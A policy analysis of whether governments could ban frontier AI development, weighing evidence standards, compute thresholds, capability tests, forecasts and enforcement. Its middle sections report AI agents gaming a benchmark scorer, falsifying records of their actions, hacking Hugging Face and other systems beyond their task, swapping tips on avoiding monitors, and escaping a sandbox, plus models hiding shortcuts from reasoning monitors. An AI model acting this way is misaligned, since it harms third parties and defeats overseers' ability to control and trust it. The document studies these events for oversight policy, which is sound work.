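The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". The same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution.

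In its favour, the accord covers training, when the summer's incidents happened, as well as release. Companies could also start on it immediately, without waiting years for a statute, and change their methods as they learn. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord, though, lacks most of the parts of a trigger. Its four layers specify what companies should monitor, but they set no level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a model. The auditors report to the company's board, and no public agency has a role. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, and developers that did not sign it have promised nothing. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated the matter as settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

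On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported, in Basu's summary, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report weakened the case for self-policing, because an internal team and a board committee would have helped only if the executives had listened to them. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which would make a ban on superintelligence even harder to define in American law.

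### How much evidence to demand

Many opponents of a ban say they would accept strict rules if the evidence supported them. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, Narayanan and other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted policy to address *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find online, restricting it protects nobody. They also proposed a plan, much like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, that matches possible findings, such as a particular capability or harm, with policy responses.

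Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding a high standard of evidence can become a way to avoid acting. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research while their products did harm. Casper and colleagues add that the evidence on AI is skewed, because companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose, and because researchers find it easier to study familiar, measurable harms than ones that have never occurred. A government that acts only on the published record will therefore tend to neglect the newest dangers. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

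The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also ask for more transparency and better monitoring of harm, and do not insist on waiting for a disaster. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani helped to write, accepts simulations and adversarial tests as evidence alongside observed harm. It gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose effects people could predict without seeing one explode.

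Bommasani and colleagues would have governments restrict a model only after tests or incidents show that it adds a serious risk. Casper and colleagues would have them act while the evidence is still thin, requiring disclosure and investigation on a credible suspicion of such a risk and basing any stronger measures on the findings. Neither group says how much evidence would justify banning a whole line of development.

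British policy is an example of why the dispute matters. After the attack on Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month, Narayan (2026) told Byrne's committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then listed ten gaps in British policy. Several concern evidence: the government has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no compulsory incident reporting. It also has no power to restrict or halt deployment if there is evidence of danger.

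Reynolds nevertheless rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, calling it counter-productive. A government that waits for evidence but refuses the power to collect it risks the delay that Casper and colleagues describe. The government's best defence is that a legal duty might yield less evidence, if American companies responded by keeping their models away from AISI. The voluntary arrangement works for now. In October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But keeping that access had taken weeks of talks with the companies and the US government, and either could end it.

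## Can tests and forecasts give warning in time?

Legal access to models would help a government only if tests could show in time what it needs to know. A trigger could also rely on training compute or experts' forecasts, either of which can give a signal before a dangerous model exists.

### Training compute

An inspector can estimate the compute for a training run from the number of chips and how long the developer plans to use them. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so a very large run is a good reason to examine it closely.

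A compute trigger can also stop a harmless model. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as much compute as the MIRI draft would allow. Anyone has been able to download it since January 2025, and no catastrophe has followed. MIRI accepts that a cautious limit will produce false alarms like this one.

The trigger can also miss a dangerous model, because people can make a model more capable after training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better *scaffolding* (the tools and instructions around it). The model then exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times, with no change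 in its training compute.

Algorithmic progress is also a problem for any fixed compute limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Because the range is so wide, compute is more useful for choosing which models to examine than for deciding which to prohibit.

### What a test can prove

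Barnett and Thiergart wrote their paper at MIRI, but their main argument does not depend on MIRI's view of extinction. Tests set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A model that completes a task certainly has the ability the task requires, but when a model fails, the evaluators may have used the wrong instructions, tools or extra training, and they have no principled way to find out. Anyone who relied on the first GPT-4 Turbo result would have underestimated the model's success rate twentyfold.

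This matters less for misuse than for loss of control. To rule out misuse, evaluators have to find every dangerous ability that an attacker could find. They might manage this by testing versions of the model that attackers cannot get, such as one without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights. A system acting on its own, however, could use abilities that no human had brought out. Models may also behave differently during tests.

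Developers can also make bad behaviour harder to detect by accident. Google's "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement.

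To get warning before a dangerous ability appears, companies look for *precursors*, easier abilities that they expect a model to acquire first. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this can fail if the dangerous ability follows so soon that it appears before the next round of tests. It can also fail if a single improvement produces both abilities at once, and then more frequent testing would not help. For loss of control, even a test at the end of training may be too late, because training the model and using it internally could already be dangerous. They conclude that tests can at best "indicate the latest point at which action must be taken".

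This objection is weaker against rules that restrict models once they have shown a dangerous ability, because those rules need only a lower bound on what a model can do, which tests can provide. It is stronger against rules that treat every task a model fails as evidence of safety. Those rules need an upper bound, and Barnett and Thiergart give good reasons to think that current methods cannot supply one.

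### Hacking tests in 2026

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a hacking test that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI then built a series of harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to learn whether a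 model could find and exploit a way in by itself.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". But the test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore does not show that a customer could break into a real company with the public version. The missing safeguards matter less for a rule about development, since someone who stole the weights could try to remove the safeguards.

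The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and found a more gradual change than a jump from no successes to nothing but successes. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved an "elite" challenge. On a separate test of complete attack workflows, the average rose from 27% to 59%. Sol therefore already had some of the relevant skills. A test that counts only complete success doesn't show such partial progress and can make a danger seem to come without warning, so a regulator who wants early warning should use graded scores.

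The dates are less encouraging. Four months after AISI reported the first success on its weakly defended network, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, appeared on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

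### Measuring research ability

The most relevant tests for recursive self-improvement measure how much AI research a model can do. OpenAI's November report on research acceleration estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. In October their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the overall figure can change when they delegate different work, even if the models do not improve.

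METR uses a fixed set of tasks instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, and then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. Such a curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

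In January 2026, METR (2026) was testing models on 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, so the newest models failed few of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, measured by how long tasks take a person, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

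The 27 hours apply to tasks with answers that METR can check, and models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's own report also suggests a shorter horizon, since its agents complete about half of tasks that take two to four hours, not 27 hours. A trigger based on METR's benchmark could therefore go off well before models can do the work that people worry about.

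### How far below the danger a trigger must sit

The doubling time can be used to estimate roughly how early a trigger must go off. If the time horizon doubles every *T* months and a restriction takes effect *L* months after the trigger, the horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> in the meantime. The trigger must be set below the level the government wants to prevent by at least that factor. With a delay of 18 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles five times, so the trigger must be set at no more than 1/32 of that level.

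Suppose a government wants to prevent models with a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. This level is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that danger begins there. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, or roughly nine and a half months.

| Delay from trigger to effect | Growth during the delay | Highest workable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 94 hours |
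| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 53 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 17 hours |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 5.2 hours |
| 24 months | 102-fold | 1.6 hours |

If the law took 18 months, the trigger would have had to be set at about five hours. On the same trend, public models had passed that level by the spring of 2026, so a government that started drafting today would be too late.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

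- The time horizon is a fair measure of the danger.
- The doubling time stays the same.
- No developer has a private model that is well ahead of the public ones.
- The restriction works fully on the day it takes effect.

The last two assumptions are optimistic, since companies keep some models internal and inspections take time to set up. Naam's comparison suggests the first may be too pessimistic. If real work lags behind the benchmark by a factor of about 33, the lag is as large as the whole margin for an 18-month law.

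These estimates also depend on how accurately METR has measured the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Errors up to that size would put the 167-hour level between about 5 and 14 months away, still less than 18. Even a 10% error in the doubling time would change the margin for an 18-month delay from a factor of 32 to about 23 or 47.

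Estimates for hacking have been less stable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. To cover an 18-month delay, the safety margin would have to be a factor of about 5 under the first estimate and about 14 under the second. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend.

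The delay affects the result more than any of these errors does. If a law is already in force and officials need only three months to apply it, the trigger can be set at more than half the level to be prevented.

### How forecasts have erred

Forecasts can give a longer warning, but recent ones have missed in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR employee, withdrew predictions for 2026 that the employee had made about a month earlier, because they were too conservative. It suggested instead a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure was 27 hours, although it was measured on harder tasks.

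The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake and underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. In November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, some company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would rather rely on than its entire human research staff.

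Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind this revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A government could hardly base a criminal prohibition on findings like these unless its own officials had seen the evidence.

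Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why the overall pace of progress may also be a late signal. Progress comes from both more compute and better methods, and AI mainly speeds up the methods. For the overall pace to double, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter about equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the figure at around ten today, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The model is simple and its inputs are uncertain, but it fits fairly well with the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported. A company that waits for the overall pace to double may have changed how it does research long before then.

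Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That same week, Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic has since said that it met the threshold.

Larger panels expect much slower change. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation ("Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", June 2026). Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The milestones differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a gap of two decades. The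 panel answered before the summer's incidents and METR's assessment, so its members may have changed their minds.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Seventeen thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep the most advanced research systems for internal use, which would leave outsiders with less evidence as the danger grew.

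The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited many because they had worked on the subject or other participants recommended them. The split between company and university researchers is also incomplete. The academics Hinton and Bengio wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others.

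The interviewees disagreed about *red lines*, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger. Another warned that setting limits early could hold back useful work, but that late ones are "useless when you actually need them". Several sceptics preferred mandatory reporting to a fixed threshold.

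Field and colleagues also asked interviewees what evidence would change their minds. Some mentioned a time horizon of 40 hours, and one suggested AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. If METR's trend holds, public models should reach 40 hours in about two months, and Anthropic's staff already report a speed-up of more than tenfold. If the interviewees were right about what these signs mean, the evidence is already appearing, but forecasters' estimates still differ by two decades.

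### Whether a rule can wait for consensus

A rule that waits for most experts to agree would work if change is as slow as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects, because governments would have years to watch the evidence build. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the rule would almost certainly fail, because half the panel would have to bring their estimates forward by about twenty years and legislators would then need time to pass the law. One striking report can change a small group's forecast in days, but a large and varied panel would probably want to see the data, which companies can withhold.

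An if-then rule can work even when people disagree about the future, because someone who expects little change before 2050 can still accept that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs. A trigger based on independent evaluators' results on a test chosen beforehand would therefore work better than one that requires agreement about the future.

Evaluators could find out whether precursors give enough warning by publishing their predictions. For each dangerous ability, they would name the precursor, the score that counts as a warning and the number of months they expect between the warning and the ability. They would then test successive models from several developers, including models in internal use. If the time between warning and ability was longer than the legal delay in every case, governments would have good reason to rely on such triggers. If a dangerous ability appeared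 without its precursor, that would show that tests alone are not enough. Hacking provides one rough case so far, in which about four months passed between a first success on a weakly defended network and a model whose developer could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level.

It should be clearer by the end of 2027 which forecasters are right. If no company has automated its research staff by then, and none has deliberately slowed down, the AI Futures Project's central forecast will have been wrong. If a company has automated its research staff, the panel's median will look far too late, but a government that waited for this result would be deciding after the event it wanted to prevent.

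## Do accidents and near misses lead to prohibitions?

People who trust neither tests nor forecasts often expect governments to act only once something has gone wrong. They hope that a small accident, or "warning shot", will convince governments (*E*) before anyone has a model that could do catastrophic harm (*D*). Such an accident could supply evidence that no test can. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and a sceptic can dismiss a forecast as opinion, but an accident is harder to dismiss because it has already happened.

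A warning shot leads to a prohibition only if four steps happen in turn. Somebody has to notice the incident and make it public. Investigators have to work out what happened. They then have to trace the cause to the technology itself, since a cause specific to one careless company would call for a fine or a repair instead. Finally, somebody needs to have a response ready while people are still paying attention. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones had, all four would happen only about 24% of the time. At 90% each, they would all happen about 66% of the time.

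### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best example so far is the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It began with research models that OpenAI started training in May and did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving one another notes in an internal software store. On 26 May one of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed such behaviour that month, but the staff who dealt with an outage of the store in early July did not know how far the behaviour had gone. They closed some of the gaps, rebuilt the store and let hacking tests resume.

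The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through one specified flaw. Some of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among them. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a way to produce the right answer to any task by cheating. However, they had read a published description of the benchmark and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had reached the answer, so they spent days trying to make the cheating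 look legitimate. They divided up the work, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. The attack could not have improved their results, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined anyway. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

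OpenAI's safeguards did not end the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped simultaneously early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access, it linked the attack to its agents.

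Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI later added that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more related incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and leaks of ChatGPT users' private images.

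### What investigators concluded

METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer. At least a fifth of the agents in its data showed interest in falsifying records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

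OpenAI blamed its training as well as its security. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents had increasingly tried to cheat by probing the systems around them, and the training had rewarded this. The company had also run its internal tests without protections found in the products its customers use. Later tests showed that using the ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce attempts to compromise its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

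A government considering a ban would need to know more than this. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well the safeguards worked. METR also had far more material than three people could read in six days. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

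Even so, the investigation changed what outsiders knew about the attack. Until METR published its findings on 26 August, people believed that one or two agents had carried it out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Another episode had stayed hidden for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that for about two months, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup. Independent researchers reconstructed the pages and published their findings in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for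 reporting such behaviour. Outsiders could find this episode because it happened on a public website, but they could not have found the notes in OpenAI's internal store.

### The second escape

On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring for its research models. On 20 September an agent got out again while training on a search task. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety argument was based on the assumptions that the model "could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

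The first assumption was false and the second was correct. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this alert was in that category, the pause came about two hours late.

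OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days. Kahn adds that the research group Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented on that finding when Kahn wrote.

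### From July to December

On 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had earlier suspended internal access to another model after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. After the attack, OpenAI halted the riskiest research and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. At about the same time, METR urged companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, as The Decoder reported.

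In August OpenAI introduced its new monitoring rules, and members of Congress called for new measures, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Lieu's office promoted. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on models' capabilities, and backed four California bills on issues such as independent safety assessments.

The Sanders–Casar and Sobel bills, Amodei's call to slow down and the voluntary White House accord all came in September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November Amodei outlined a federal law and Anthropic announced its delay. As far as is publicly known, no government had banned frontier AI development by early December 2026.

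The incident clearly caused some of this. OpenAI gave two reasons for its summer slowdown: the attack and the hacking ability of its Astra model. The first restrictions came immediately after the attack, but the company did not decide until 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It then began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, which it says was because of the model's ability. The attack therefore probably explains the first pause, and Astra's ability probably explains some of the later rules.

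Much of the political activity started before the breach. Campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. In May OpenAI (2026) published a framework showing how its practices fitted new Californian and European rules, and in June Amodei proposed a power to block models. Scientific American noted that the Trump administration had also already tried to restrict access to models that were good at hacking. The breach seems to have brought these proposals more attention and support without changing their content much.

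### Focusing events

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares how hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect policy. Birkland calls a disaster a *focusing event* if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He found that an event's effect depends heavily on who is organised to use it to press for change. In the United States, a professional community of scientists and engineers pressed for better policy after each earthquake. There was much less of a community like this for hurricanes, even though they often did more damage.

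The grounding of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in March 1989 is the best-known example of an accident that led to regulation. Congress had argued about oil spill liability since the 1970s without agreeing, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act less than 17 months after the spill. The act made shipowners liable for more of the damage and required new tankers to have double hulls, but it did not ban the transport of oil.

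That comparison makes the lack of an AI ban less surprising. By early December 2026, only about four and a half months had passed since OpenAI admitted its role, so it is too early to conclude that the incident will produce no law. But with AI, 17 months may be too long to wait. If the 3.6-month doubling time METR estimated in November held for that long, models' time horizons would grow about 26-fold.

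The Hugging Face attack also fits Birkland's definition imperfectly. It was sudden and everyone learned of it at the same time, but the direct victim was one technology company that recovered quickly. With dozens of similar incidents now public, each new one is less surprising. Even accidents that kill no one can lead to a halt, as when laboratory accidents contributed to the American pause on some virus research in 2014. But officials could stop that research by withholding public money, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI.

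Yudkowsky and Soares accept that warning shots may come, but argue that people must prepare now to make use of them. Birkland's findings support this argument. An accident draws attention to a problem without settling what to do about it, so people with a plan ready have the advantage, even if their plan is the wrong one. Hugging Face, for instance, found that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It used an openly downloadable model instead, and advised other defenders to have a capable one ready. That advice is sensible after a hack, but it gives people a reason to spread capable models more widely, which would make a ban harder to enforce.

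Preparation has improved since July, because there are now draft bills and at least one company's proposal for a federal law. Governments still haven't agreed on a finding that would bring any of these into force. Without one, supporters and opponents of a ban will each interpret the next incident in their own way, as they have this one.

### Two readings of the same incident

Supporters of a ban think the summer's events showed that developers cannot reliably contain their own models, and that the next failure could involve a more capable one. But the events can also be read as a nearly harmless accident that exposed weaknesses while they were still easy to fix, which is much how aviation became safer. People had a similar argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which part of the reactor core melted but the containment building held.

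OpenAI's record offers some support for the hopeful reading. Before July, the company took weeks to understand what its agents were doing, but by September its monitors needed 15 minutes. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets out several layers of protection, including isolated research environments and close monitoring of models used internally. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This finding may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI had refined its methods using what it learned from investigating the breach.

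Some of the progress may also be fragile. Monitors partly depend on models' written reasoning, which does not always accurately describe what the models are doing (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it designs its training to reduce this risk. The September escape came only 33 days after the company announced its improvements.

Neither escape shows which of the two readings is right. In July the main safeguards were missing, so the attack provides little evidence of how well they work. In September one safeguard failed to block the agent, another detected it and a third failed to stop it. An incident is strong evidence for one reading only if it is much more likely under that reading than under the other.

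An escape would best support the alarming reading if every announced safeguard was switched on and working as designed, and an outsider discovered the breach first. This would be especially so if the agents had been hiding from human overseers to keep their access after the task was over, for example by copying their own weights elsewhere. In July they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. Investigators would need the full records to tell these motives apart, and the power to examine questions without the company's consent.

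A year without reported incidents would be weak evidence for the hopeful reading, because OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode until others found it. Stronger evidence would be safeguards that stopped every deliberate attempt to break containment with increasingly capable models. OpenAI has begun such trials. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the company's strongest models, when set to attack its defences, found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better to find these gaps in a trial than in an accident, but so far OpenAI has chosen the trials and judged the results itself. A public evaluator could repeat the trials on each new model before training continues, and publish how many attempts succeeded and how long each took to stop.

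## Could a ban still be enforced once the evidence was in?

Better investigations would help governments decide whether to ban a technology, but only if they could still enforce a ban when the investigations ended. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines whether governments could stop development later if they concluded that the risks were unacceptable, and how they could lose that ability. He does not argue for stopping now. He works at MIRI, which favours a ban, and bases his account of enforcement on MIRI's draft agreement, which he helped write.

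### Why training is easier to police than use

Barnett assumes a system in which states cap training compute, gather AI chips in monitored data centres and restrict research, as they would under MIRI's draft. People could keep running existing models, because Barnett does not count these as "catastrophically dangerous".

He uses that term broadly, to cover any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that can do much of the work of AI research would therefore count even if it could not hurt anyone itself. Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for automated research, so it is debatable whether the leading models of December 2026 still fall outside the definition. If they fall inside it, the easier kind of enforcement is no longer possible.

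A ban is easier to enforce if it covers only training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and inspectors can find a site with 100,000 chips from its electricity use or from satellite images. Once trained, the model can run on a few chips, which are harder to find because they fit in an ordinary server room.

Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, since developers run the model on many chips at once and save it at intervals. Even with a tamper-proof log of those copies, somebody might recover the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers data from physical signals such as a chip's power use, and the developer could do this more easily than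 any outsider. A company that had deleted everything might therefore be unable to prove it to a rival state.

If Barnett is right, the moment when somebody has a dangerous model (*D*) and the point of no return (*N*) may be close together, and a ban imposed between them would have little time to work. But governments would not lose all control at once. A stolen model on a few hidden chips can do only a limited amount of work, and running thousands of copies to do AI research would again require a large data centre. How much this limit helps depends on the danger. One copy might be enough to help design a pathogen, but probably not to replace a research laboratory.

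### What governments could not undo

Barnett describes 15 developments that could make enforcement harder or impossible. He sorts them into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | – | States lose track of existing chips; states lose track of new production | Chip owners defeat the monitoring |
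| Compute limits | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Developers spread training over many small sites; restrictions on research fail | – |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; its weights get out; one that can sustain itself gets loose | – | – |
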